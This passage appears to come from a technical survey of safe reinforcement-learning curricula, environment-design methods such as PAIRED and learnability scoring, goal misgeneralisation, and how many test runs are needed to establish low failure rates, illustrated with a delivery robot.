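$$\min_{\varrho}\; W(\varrho, \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_r(x) \ge \zeta \ \text{ for every task } x \text{ in } \varrho, \qquad W(\varrho, \varrho_+) \le \epsilon$$

Here ϱ is the new mix, φ is the mix of final tasks, and ϱ<sub>+</sub> is a mix of tasks at which the agent has recently succeeded. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the tasks in one mix would have to move to match those in another. *V<sub>r</sub>*(*x*) is the current policy's expected return on task *x*. The practice tasks should be as close as possible to the final ones, as long as the agent's expected return on each is at least ζ and the mix stays close to the tasks at which the agent has recently succeeded.

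This formula does not include cost. The shortest way to move goals from the bottom of the maze to the top is through the hazards, so CURROT places many goals in them early in training. The agent can earn a high return on these goals because they are nearby, but it has to enter a hazard to reach them. A constrained agent then either exceeds its cost limit or stays out and fails the task.

The delivery robot could have the same problem. Suppose it must learn to reach addresses on the far side of a building site. If the designer moves the practice address slightly closer to the final one each day, the practice address will soon be in the middle of the site, even though the safe route goes around it.

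### Low cost first, then high reward

Koprulu and colleagues' own method, Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), adds a second condition to the formula. The expected cost of every practice task must be at most a threshold *D̃*. An untrained agent may not meet either condition on any task, so SCG works in three phases:

1. **Low cost.** SCG keeps a store of successful tasks. A task counts as successful if the agent's cost on it is no higher than the median cost in the store. SCG looks for new practice tasks near the successful ones, giving the most weight to those with the lowest cost. This phase ends when the median cost falls to *D̃*.
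2. **High reward.** A task now counts as successful if the agent's return is at least the median return in the store. This phase ends when the median return reaches ζ.
3. **Final tasks.** A task counts as successful only if its return is at least ζ and its cost is at most *D̃*. The practice tasks now move towards the final ones.

Using the median makes the standard rise as better tasks replace worse ones. In the maze, SCG began with goals that were easy to reach because their tolerance was wide, then moved them up the safe right-hand side while narrowing the tolerance. It still placed some goals inside hazards or walls, but the agent could get close enough to them from outside.

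### Equal final results can hide different amounts of harm

For a fair comparison, every method trained the same learner, PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the price of cost as it learns. There were ten training runs in the maze and five in each of two harder domains. In one of these, a simulated car drives to a goal. In the other, the agent pushes a box to a goal past a dead end where it can get trapped. The cost limit was zero in all three, so violation regret was simply the total expected cost of training. The main results in the maze were:

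| Choice of practice tasks | Final policy | Violation regret |
|---|---|---|
| SCG | no cost, reliably successful | lowest of the reliable methods |
| CURROT | no cost, reliably successful | high |
| CURROT with cost subtracted from reward | usually successful | similar to SCG or lower |
| CURROT with a cost condition instead of a reward condition | success varied widely | similar to SCG or lower |
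| No curriculum | successful in only some runs | lowest of all |

The final policies from SCG and CURROT look equally good, but their violation regret differs. Training without a curriculum would look best on violation regret alone, though it did not reliably teach the agent the task. Koprulu and colleagues suggest that agents trained this way may become too cautious to succeed. An agent that never leaves its corner has no violation regret, so the measure is useful only for comparing methods that also teach the task.

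Training directly on the final tasks, without a curriculum, gave low violation regret only in the maze, and in the other two domains it gave some of the highest. SCG was the only method that reliably combined zero final cost with the highest success rate in all three domains. Four other curriculum methods, which choose tasks by criteria such as learning progress or intermediate difficulty, did worse. In the maze, agents trained with these methods failed on the final tasks.

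Unlike Foglino and colleagues' totals, these regret figures cover the tasks the agent practised. Only the goal and its tolerance change between Koprulu and colleagues' tasks, so a robot could practise where it will work, and its violations there would do real damage. Koprulu and colleagues also tested the policies on the final tasks throughout training, and in the maze SCG was the last method to stop accumulating violations on that test. SCG's advantage therefore depends on keeping the agent away from the final tasks until it is ready.

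### Which parts of SCG matter?

Koprulu and colleagues retrained SCG in the box-pushing domain with some of its phases removed. Without the first two phases, violation regret was highest and learning was slowest. Removing only the low-cost phase raised regret slightly, but several final policies were unsafe. Removing only the high-reward phase made little difference to regret, although the agent learned somewhat more slowly. The low-cost phase therefore seems more important for safety than the high-reward phase.

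SCG also needs careful tuning. Lowering the cost threshold *D̃* from 1 to 0.5 reduced violation regret in some runs, but in several it led to policies that still incurred cost on the final tasks. SCG normally shifts weight between cost and reward over ten rounds. Using five or twenty lowered the success rate and made regret more variable. In real-world training, each tuning run would cause its own violations, which the reported regret does not include.

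Koprulu and colleagues acknowledge that SCG doesn't guarantee any limit on total violations during training. If the first practice tasks are unsafe, SCG may also take several rounds to find safe ones. They suggest combining it with a learner that does guarantee safety. The results for the two harder domains come from only five runs each. In CRAX's similar box-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues found that even with ten runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 30% either side of the average.

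### Agents that never reach the final task

A designer can also choose the practice tasks by hand. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, Toonen and Simão built a sequence of seven navigation tasks, each slightly harder than the last, mainly by changing the hazards' positions. In one version, the agent moved on after fixed amounts of training; in an adaptive version, only after enough rounds in which it completed an episode and its expected cost was low enough.

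With PPO-Lagrangian, the adaptive curriculum gave the lowest violation regret on the three hardest tasks. Agents trained directly on those tasks committed many safety violations at the start of training. The curriculum reduced this initial burst, but its agents earned slightly lower returns.

However, an adaptive agent might never qualify for the final task. Most agents that used PPO-Lagrangian reached it, but most that used two other learners, CUP and FOCOPS, did not. An agent that never faces the hardest hazards cannot break the limit there, so its low regret is little evidence of safety. Even the PPO-Lagrangian agents succeeded on the hardest task less than 30% of the time, with or without a curriculum.

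### An instructor that steps in before harm

An earlier approach keeps the task the same and has an instructor intervene when the agent gets into danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) compare this to fitting training wheels to a child's bicycle. The instructor has a set of interventions, each with its own *trigger states*. When the agent enters one of these states, the instructor moves it to a safe state. For example, the instructor might steer the delivery robot back to the middle of the pavement when it comes within half a metre of the kerb.

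Turchetta and colleagues proved that the agent stays safe while learning if the trigger states include every unsafe state and no action taken outside them can lead directly to an unsafe state. Safety after training requires another condition, because the agent could learn to rely on resets. If the trained robot may crash on at most 1% of trips, its resets and crashes together must average no more than 0.01 per trip by the end of training.

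The instructor also learns which interventions to use and in what order. It tries a sequence on one agent, measures that agent's final performance, and uses the result to improve the sequence for the next agent. It doesn't need to know how to do the task. In two test environments, agents taught this way earned at least as much reward as agents trained without a curriculum. Even where the interventions could not guarantee complete safety, they made training about a thousand times safer than existing methods.

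The main requirement is a reliable way to rescue the agent. Aircraft have systems that prevent stalls, and some vehicles have ones that prevent collisions. If a robot had no similar system, someone would first have to build one. The designer would also have to train several agents before the instructor worked well.

### Changing the limit instead of the task

A designer can instead keep the task the same and start with a looser cost limit. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) proposes this for cases where violations during training are acceptable, for example in an accurate simulator. In one of its examples, an agent must cross five squares of cold river to reach its goal and may enter no more than five. Two standard constrained learners, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, stayed at the starting point. Both found the way across when the limit started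 higher and gradually fell to five.

Agents trained under a loose limit can also learn behaviour that breaks a stricter one later. In another example, the agent may enter only one river square, but it can walk around the water. Both learners found the safe path when trained under the strict limit from the start. When the limit tightened on a fixed schedule, they learned to cross the river and kept crossing it after this was forbidden. Shperberg and colleagues solved this with a dynamic schedule, which tightens the limit only after the agent's behaviour has settled and meets the current limit. If the agent settles on behaviour that breaks the limit, the method adds randomness to the agent's actions so that it tries something else.

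In a real environment, a designer can estimate in advance how many extra violations the looser limit will allow. Suppose the limit on the delivery robot's crash rate falls linearly from 5% to 1% over 1,000 trips. If the robot always uses its full allowance, it crashes 30 times on average, compared with 10 under a constant 1% limit. Its violation regret, measured against the final limit, is therefore 20. Shperberg and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for CPO, with an extra term for the learner's own errors. A designer who can tolerate only a certain amount of total harm can use the bound to choose the starting limit.

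The shape of the schedule matters too. Halfway through training, the robot's limit would be 3% on the straight-line schedule, about 2.5% on the paper's exponential schedule and about 3.8% on its cosine schedule. In the paper's experiments, the exponential schedule added the least cost during training and the cosine schedule added the most.

Those experiments used a simulated car in three crowded Safety Gym tasks, with five training runs for each combination of task, learner and schedule. Every schedule produced a higher final return than training under the strict limit throughout, but strict training incurred the least safety cost during training. With PPO-Lagrangian, the dynamic schedule raised return by 40% to 900% over strict training, depending on the task, and the final policies met the limit. With CPO, the gains were 15% to 80%, but the final policies often exceeded the limit with or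 without a schedule. Higher safety cost during training did not always lead to a better policy. The dynamic schedule had the best return in every task but added only about as much cost as the straight-line schedule.

### A separate limit for every run

*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) applies the cost limit to each run rather than to the average, so a run earns reward only if its total cost stays within the limit. Under a strict limit, an untrained agent almost never earns reward and has little to learn from. The method therefore sets the limit as close to the final one as possible while the agent still earns, on average, at least half of the maximum reward. It can choose this limit using runs the agent has already done.

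Tzannetos and colleagues show the benefit of the adaptive limit with an agent that makes a series of left or right turns. Only the route made up entirely of left turns meets the final limit. With 12 turns, an agent that chooses at random finds this route about once in 4,096 runs. Under the adaptive limit, the agent is at first rewarded for the safer half of the routes, all of which begin with a left turn. Once the agent has learned that turn, the limit tightens and the agent can learn the next one. They proved that the number of runs needed grows with the cube of the number of turns, instead of doubling with each extra turn. For 30 turns, ignoring constants, that is 27,000 runs instead of more than a billion.

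The method also worked on grid tasks where the agent had to avoid lava, and on language models that had to answer maths questions within a strict length limit. On one set of questions, a small model trained with the curriculum gave correct answers within the limit 74% of the time, compared with 61% for a model trained under the final limit from the start. Because long answers don't cause injuries, the language-model result is evidence that gradual tightening helps learning, but not that it reduces harm during training.

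The strict limit is also weaker than it sounds, because a run that breaks it earns nothing, which is no worse than a run that fails harmlessly. If a crashed trip earned the delivery robot 0, the robot would still take the short route and crash on 2% of trips. Tzannetos and colleagues tested tasks where an agent could earn full reward without breaking the limit, so they did not have to address this conflict between reward and safety.

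### Mixed results across more robots

Tomilin and colleagues tested two simple forms of staged training on the hardest level of four CRAX environments. In the curriculum version, an agent spent a third of its training on each of the three levels, from easiest to hardest. In the transfer version, it spent the first half of its training maximising reward on the hardest level without a safety constraint, then switched to a constrained method.

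| Environment | What makes it harder | Curriculum | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | smaller goals, more hazards | no improvement | no improvement |
| Reacher Reach | more hazards | improved all methods except PPO-PID | every method except FOCOPS broke the limit |
| Walker Pathway | hazards closer together | improved performance | improved performance |
| Humanoid Height | lower ceiling | improved performance | no improvement |

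Transfer reverses SCG's order by teaching reward before safety. The results in Reacher Reach support Koprulu and colleagues' choice to teach safety first, because agents that had learned to ignore the hazards struggled to become safe. In Walker Pathway, however, agents trained directly on the hardest level became too cautious and used little of their permitted cost. Starting without a cost limit helped agents use more of it. The right order may therefore depend on whether agents in a given task tend to be too reckless or too cautious.

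CRAX's curriculum is much simpler than SCG. It moves the agent to the next level after a fixed time, whether or not the agent is safe, so its failure in Point Goal does not show that SCG would fail there. The comparison also covers only final reward and cost, not violations during training. One result indirectly suggests that the curriculum could reduce those violations. On the easiest level of Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, none of the four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked ever exceeded the limit, so an agent that starts on these levels can probably spend the first third of its training there without exceeding it.

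### Practising where safety is uncertain

None of these experiments guarantees a limit on how often the finished agent will cause harm in a complex task. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use a curriculum to make such a guarantee more precise. They first train an agent with PPO and record 1,000 runs. From these they calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that a run breaks a safety rule, and a region of states that corresponds to each bound. They then use a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct states to find states between the two regions, where safety is uncertain. The agent continues training from starting points that tend to lead to these states.

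They tested this on a four-legged robot called Ant and on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The table gives the bounds on the probability of a violation, followed by the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Stage or type of further training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 11–41%, 0.62 | 21–48%, 0.80 |
| More PPO | 20–45%, 0.81 | 21–43%, 0.91 |
| Adversarial curriculum | 9–24%, 0.96 | 10–19%, 0.95 |
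| Prashant and Easwaran's method | 9–18%, 0.94 | 10–15%, 0.96 |

In Ant, additional ordinary training raised the agent's reward but also raised both bounds on its violation probability. The new method more than halved the upper bound in both environments, with little or no loss of reward compared with the best alternatives. An existing curriculum that disturbs the agent came close to matching the new method, especially in CartPole.

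The guarantee relies on several assumptions, including that every starting state is safe and that the agent's runs in training are representative of those after deployment. It also applies only to the finished policy. During training, the method by design sends the agent towards states where it may be unsafe, which is the opposite of what SCG does early on. This could raise violation regret considerably, so the method is better suited to a simulator than to a real street. The bounds are also far too high for most critical tasks, since even the best upper bound, 15%, would allow the delivery robot to crash on about one trip in seven.

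## Should training prepare an agent for the average case, the worst case or the largest regret?

A designer may know how often the delivery robot crashes on each street but not which streets it will work on. The company might send it to a quiet suburb or a crowded city centre, and nobody may be able to put a probability on either. Decision theorists call this a *decision under ignorance* and have proposed several rules for it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) matches three of these rules to three ways of choosing an agent's training environments.

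### Three rules for an unknown environment

Suppose the designer can choose one of three policies for the robot. Under policy A it drives fast, under B it slows down at junctions, and under C it drives very slowly everywhere. The table shows each policy's expected return in the two places. *Environment regret* is the gap between that return and the best return available in the same place.

| Policy | Suburb | Centre | Average | Worst | Regret in suburb | Regret in centre | Largest regret |
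|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −20 | 40 | −20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 85 | −6 | 39.5 | −6 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The *equal-weight average* treats the two places as equally likely because the designer has no reason to favour either. Dennis and colleagues trace this idea to Pierre-Simon Laplace. It favours A by half a point. *Maximin*, which they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the policy with the best worst return, which is C. *Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), selects the policy whose largest environment regret is smallest, which is B. In symbols, if *J*(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in environment θ, the rule is

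$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\,\Big[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\theta) - J(\pi,\theta)\Big]$$

This regret compares policies within one environment, whereas learning regret adds up shortfalls over the episodes of learning.

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied such rules through the axioms that they satisfy. Three small changes to the example show why no rule is satisfactory in every respect:

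| Change | Average | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | C | B |
| Count the centre as two identical environments | B | C | B |
| Add 30 to every return in the centre | A | B | B |
| Remove policy C | A | B | A |

The average depends on how the designer divides up the world. If the designer splits the centre into a northern and a southern half, the centre gets two thirds of the weight and the preferred policy changes from A to B. Maximin is sensitive to bonuses that the robot earns whatever it does, such as a higher delivery fee in the centre. Under minimax regret, removing a policy can reverse the ranking of two others, even if nobody intended to use the one removed. Without C, the best available return in the centre is −6, so the largest regret is 14 for A and 15 for B.

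Another drawback of minimax regret in critical tasks is that it treats 15 points of missed income in the suburb as nearly equal to 16 points of loss in the centre. If the negative returns in the centre come from collisions with pedestrians, a designer could reasonably choose C, the only policy with a positive return in both places. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend minimax regret, also called Savage's rule, to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. Being able to justify a decision matters, but where every policy does badly, a policy with low regret can still endanger pedestrians.

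### From rules to training methods

Dennis and colleagues start with an environment that has adjustable settings, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and use a program to choose the settings for each round of training. They call this *unsupervised environment design*. The simplest version, *domain randomisation*, chooses settings at random, so an agent that maximises its average return follows the equal-weight rule. For maximin, the designer trains an *adversary*, a second program that learns to choose settings that minimise the agent's return. For minimax regret, the adversary learns to choose settings that maximise the agent's environment regret.

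Random settings seldom produce anything like a real maze, because scattered blocks rarely line up into long corridors. The worst-case adversary can minimise the agent's return by walling off the goal. Every policy then fails, so the agent learns nothing about which actions are better. In the robot example, this is like adding a third environment where A, B and C all return −100. All three then have the same worst return, so maximin cannot distinguish between them. Their regret in the new environment is zero, so minimax regret still selects B.

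A defender of maximin could exclude hopeless environments, and Puppe and Schlag (2006) give this some support. They let each environment have its own range of possible returns and found that Milnor's axioms still single out maximin when the ranges overlap. If some environments always give lower returns than all the others, the axioms also allow a rule that ignores those environments. But the training program would have to identify the hopeless environments, and a maze that no agent has solved may still have a solution.

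Another remedy is to limit the adversary's power. Dennis and colleagues tried this with a simulated one-legged robot that learned to hop while an adversary applied twisting forces to its joints. The limit on these forces rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over the first 300 rounds. Once the worst-case adversary reached full strength, it could make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also raises the limit gradually, but ties the increase to the agent's progress. This limit, called a robustness budget, sets how far conditions may depart from normal. A small fixed budget gives little protection, while a large one can make training unstable and the policy too cautious.

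### How PAIRED estimates regret

To calculate environment regret, a program needs to know the best possible return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. The agent that the designer wants to train is the *protagonist*, and the second agent is the *antagonist*. Each round goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time.
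2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. The difference is the estimated regret.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

An unsolvable maze gives the adversary no reward, because both agents fail. If the agents' reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, because the antagonist finishes easier mazes sooner. Once the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the adversary has to find harder ones. This produces a curriculum without anyone having to rank the mazes by difficulty.

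Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes designed by people, running ten trials per maze with each of five trained agents. PAIRED agents clearly did best on the difficult mazes, but they still failed in most trials there. In Labyrinth, they reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a worst-case adversary and none for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. The differences were much smaller in simple layouts.

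They also proved that minimax regret always selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group. Maximin can select a policy that never succeeds. For example, if one policy returns 0 in both of two environments and another returns 100 in the first and −1 in the second, maximin selects the first policy, which fails in both. Maximising the average return can also select the wrong policy. In another of their examples, one policy always succeeds and averages 75, while five others average 80 under equal weights but cannot guarantee success. Changing the weights does not help, because at least one of the five will always average 80 or more.

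How closely PAIRED follows this rule depends on its antagonist. If both agents fail in a maze that has a solution, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for that maze. Luck can also make the estimate too high. In an environment where every policy succeeds half the time, the antagonist's best run will probably be a success, so the estimated regret is about 0.5 even though no policy could do better than the protagonist.

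PAIRED's guarantee also holds only at an *equilibrium*, a point where none of the programs can do better by changing its own behaviour. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training with neural networks is unlikely to reach one. In their method, the adversary assigns probabilities to a fixed list of environments and receives a bonus for spreading them out. The adversary also learns much faster than the agent. They prove that this training gets close to a local equilibrium, where neither side can do better by making a small change. The version they tested beat earlier methods in two of three test environments, but it drops some of the proof's assumptions because doing so improved performance.

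### What do the usual estimates of regret track?

Many later methods generate random environments, estimate the agent's regret in each without using an antagonist, and train the agent on those with the highest estimates. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two common estimates. *MaxMC* is the highest return the agent has earned in an environment minus the return it currently predicts for itself, averaged over the steps of a run. *Positive value loss* is the average amount by which results exceed the agent's predictions, with results below the predictions counted as zero.

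Rutherford and colleagues ran their main test in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot navigates around obstacles using laser distance readings. They gathered 2,500 environments, with a trained agent's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and calculated two estimates of regret for each, MaxMC and positive value loss. MaxMC rose slightly with the agent's success rate, although true regret should fall. Positive value loss was so noisy that it was high for many environments the agent had already mastered. Training methods that rely on these estimates therefore spend much of their time on environments from which the agent has little left to learn. The researchers suspect that the agent predicts its own returns badly because it sees only a small part of its surroundings.

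They proposed scoring environments by *learnability* instead. If the agent solves an environment with probability *p*, its learnability is

$$p\,(1-p)$$

The learnability score is 0 if the agent always fails or always succeeds, 0.09 if it succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.25, the maximum, if it succeeds half the time. With the default settings, the method tries the current policy in 5,000 random environments and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. The agent then trains on an equal mix of these and new random environments, and the method makes a new selection after every 50 updates.

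Learnability indicates where practice will help, so a curriculum based on it can leave out the environments that matter most for safety. If the delivery robot fails on every icy street, those streets score zero, the same as streets it has mastered. They return to the curriculum only if practice elsewhere makes the robot succeed on some of them.

Rutherford and colleagues also tested a method that used nearly exact regret. They restricted it to environments with a solution and scored each by the agent's failure rate, 1 − *p*. It performed about as well as learnability in the single-robot JaxNav tests. This suggests that the problem lies more in the estimates of regret than in training on high regret. The same score did badly when the program could also choose environments with no solution, because it favoured them.

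Regret can be misleading even when it is calculated exactly. Suppose the best policy for one maze returns 1, but an agent that cannot see round the corners can never average more than 0.7. Its regret in that maze will never fall below 0.3, so an adversary may keep choosing the maze long after the agent has learned all it can. Monette and colleagues discuss this problem, known as *regret stagnation*. They also extend learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes by using the variance of the agent's returns, which equals *p*(1 − *p*) when the return is either 0 or 1. Both versions assume that the environment is deterministic, because otherwise returns may vary through chance alone.

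Testing a policy in thousands of environments is practical in a fast simulator but expensive or dangerous on real machines. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) addresses this problem by predicting how difficult each task will be for the agent, so the agent doesn't have to attempt every candidate first. Prashant and Easwaran's curriculum prioritises situations where safety is uncertain, much as selecting tasks by learnability prioritises those where success is uncertain.

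### Ranking agents by their worst environments

Rutherford and colleagues argue that the usual practice of testing agents on a few hand-designed environments is arbitrary and doesn't show how an agent copes with its own hardest cases. They generated 10,000 random solvable environments and ran each agent ten times in every one. They then reran each agent in the α% of environments where it had succeeded least often and reported its average success there. This applies CVaR, the average over the worst α% of cases, to environments instead of episode returns.

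The measure can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose two delivery robots each succeed on 90% of trips across 1,000 neighbourhoods. The first succeeds on 90% of trips in every neighbourhood, while the second always succeeds in 900 neighbourhoods and always fails in the other 100. In their worst 10% of neighbourhoods, the first robot succeeds on 90% of trips and the second on none. The second round of runs is important because the first robot will fail three or more times out of ten in some neighbourhoods by chance, and without new runs the test would count those chance failures as a weakness.

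This test showed differences between training methods that were hard to see in average success. In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar success over the full set of environments, including training on purely random ones. In the worst few per cent, agents trained on learnable environments did better than those trained with the usual regret estimates. In Minigrid, a standard set of maze tasks, most methods also performed similarly on the designed mazes, but the learnability method did clearly better on the worst random ones.

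The test still depends on how the program generates environments. If only one in a million has an icy slope, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none. The score also counts only success, so a robot that stops safely before reaching the goal scores the same as one that hits a wall.

### Practising rare and severe tasks

Sometimes a designer knows roughly how common each kind of task is, but the severe ones are too rare for the agent to learn from. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Risk-Aware Curriculum Generation for Heavy-Tailed Task Distributions*. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme cases are individually rare but together make up a substantial share. The Cauchy distribution, which they used, puts about 20% of cases more than three scale units from the centre, whereas a normal distribution puts about 0.3% more than three standard deviations away.

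The training method RACGEN runs two curricula at once. The main one begins with easy tasks and moves towards the real distribution as the agent's return improves. The second selects tasks in which the agent's returns are among the worst and gives it extra practice on them. Like Greenberg and colleagues' training for CVaR, it narrows gradually to the worst cases, but the goal is still a high average return over the real distribution. RACGEN is therefore a way to train better for the average case when that average includes many unusual tasks.

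Koprulu and colleagues compared RACGEN with six other curriculum methods and with training directly on the real distribution. In the first task, the agent had to pass through a door whose position and width varied. Over ten training runs, RACGEN's returns were significantly higher than those of every other method (*p* < 0.0001). In the second task, the agent had to land a spacecraft under varying gravity and wind. RACGEN again beat the six other curricula, but over only five training runs, and landings succeeded only about 65% of the time on average.

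The researchers also tested the extra practice without the main curriculum. In the door task, agents trained this way improved quickly and then stopped improving. In the spacecraft task, they also beat agents trained with the six other curricula, although their lowest returns were more spread out than RACGEN's. The main curriculum therefore seems to have mattered more in the door task.

In the spacecraft task, RACGEN did best in the difficult and moderately difficult conditions but received less reward than some other methods in the easiest ones. Koprulu and colleagues attribute this to the share of training spent on hard tasks. For a critical task, slightly lower reward in easy conditions is usually acceptable if it helps the agent avoid crashes in hard ones. RACGEN also requires the designer to assume the general shape of the task distribution, and a wrong assumption could leave the agent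 with too little practice on the dangerous tasks.

### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can also fail in a new environment because it has learned to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to seek the corner rather than the cheese. It then navigates skilfully to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

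Training on average return gives only a weak signal against pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse is trained to reach cheese, the cheese is in the corner in all but one of 1,000 mazes, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can easily produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can count as nearly optimal when the share of training environments that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the remaining training error.

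In theory, minimax regret rules this out. If the mouse can see the whole maze, some policy acts perfectly in every maze and so has no regret. A policy within 0.01 of the minimax-regret optimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, including those with cheese in unusual places. Its average return stays within 0.01 of the best possible, however common those mazes become after training. The guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only part of its environment, because some regret may be unavoidable.

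Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid tasks. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, so the mouse could learn to seek the dish instead. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training mazes for this task had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was sensible, but the test mazes had ten keys and three chests. Across experiments, between 0.001% and 10% of the training mazes distinguished the right goal from the wrong one, and almost all of the test mazes did.

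Agents trained on random mazes learned the right goal in the corner and key tasks when about 10% of the mazes distinguished it from the wrong one, and in the dish task when about 1% did. With smaller shares, they still earned high returns in ordinary mazes, so testing them on those would not have revealed the problem. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The most robust method made new mazes by editing existing ones and used exact regret, which a program calculated by solving each maze. It succeeded in all three tasks even when only one training maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

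Exact regret is rarely available outside such small tasks, and the practical estimate was less reliable. It compared the agent's current return with the highest return the agent had earned in the same maze. With this estimate, the maze-editing method did worse in the key task than training on random mazes did. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing mazes, so the agent seldom earned a high return there by chance. The estimated regret was therefore too low, because the agent's highest return was below what was possible, and this steered training away from the mazes the agent most needed.

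An adversary must also be able to find or create the relevant environments. When no training maze distinguished the goals, methods that only selected from existing mazes could not help, but the maze-editing method still worked if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. All of these methods assume that the reward is correct even in unusual environments. If the delivery robot's designer forgot to penalise driving through a playground, an adversary that searches for high regret could train the robot to take that shortcut.

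## How much testing shows that the objective was met?

Every objective described so far depends on probabilities that an operator can only estimate from a limited number of runs. If two agents or two curricula differ by less than the error in those estimates, the operator can't tell which one better meets the objective, however well the objective matches what the operator wants.

### What 100 test trips can show

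Suppose the operator tests a robot on 100 trips along the short route, where it crashes on 2% of trips. The probability of seeing no crashes is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%. The table shows what the operator would estimate for each number of crashes seen, with a crash again scoring −1,000. The true values are 78 for expected return and −340 for the 5% CVaR, the average of the worst 5% of trips. The long route scores 70 on both.

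| Crashes in 100 trips | Probability | Estimated expected return | Estimated 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 27% | 89 | −120 |
| 2 | 27% | 78 | −340 |
| 3 | 18% | 67 | −560 |
| 4 | 9% | 56 | −780 |
| 5 or more | 5% | 45 or less | −1,000 |

The CVaR estimate uses only five trips, so each extra crash moves it by 220 points. An operator who relies on it still picks the right route for that objective 87% of the time, because a single crash puts the short route far below 70. The estimate of expected return is much more precise, but an operator who relies on that picks the right route for it only 68% of the time, because the two routes' expected returns differ by only 8 points. Estimating the short route's expected return to within 8 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,400 trips.

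A limit on crashes needs a separate calculation. If the crash rate were 1% or more, 299 trips in a row without a crash would happen less than 5% of the time, so 299 crash-free trips show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. An operator who decides beforehand to allow one crash needs 473 trips to show the same thing.

This test also fails many robots that meet the limit. A robot with a crash rate of 0.5% gets through 299 trips without a crash only 22% of the time. The operator can make the test fairer by planning more trips and allowing a few crashes, but crashes on real streets cause harm.

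### Failure rates of one in a million

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a small value *p* takes about 3/*p* runs without a failure. Showing that a robot crashes on fewer than one trip in a million therefore takes about 3 million trips without a crash. A fleet of 1,000 robots each making 20 trips a day would need 150 days, and changing the policy during that time would mean starting again.

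Even in simulation, random testing can take more episodes than training. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using up to 300,000 episodes for each. In the median case, the trained agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

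Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than showing that it is below a limit. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, studied a simulated four-legged robot that failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. They calculate that observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 ordinary runs. An estimate based on 100 failures still has a margin of error of about 20% either side. Estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate with the same precision takes 100 million runs.

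### Testing where failures are likely

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes *falsification*, which searches for any example of a failure, from estimating the probability of failure. Falsification helps engineers find faults to repair, but it doesn't measure how often those faults will cause failures, and a search may find nothing because it was a poor search. The survey describes probability estimates as important for certification.

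*Importance sampling* estimates the probability by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service and then correcting for this:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i$$

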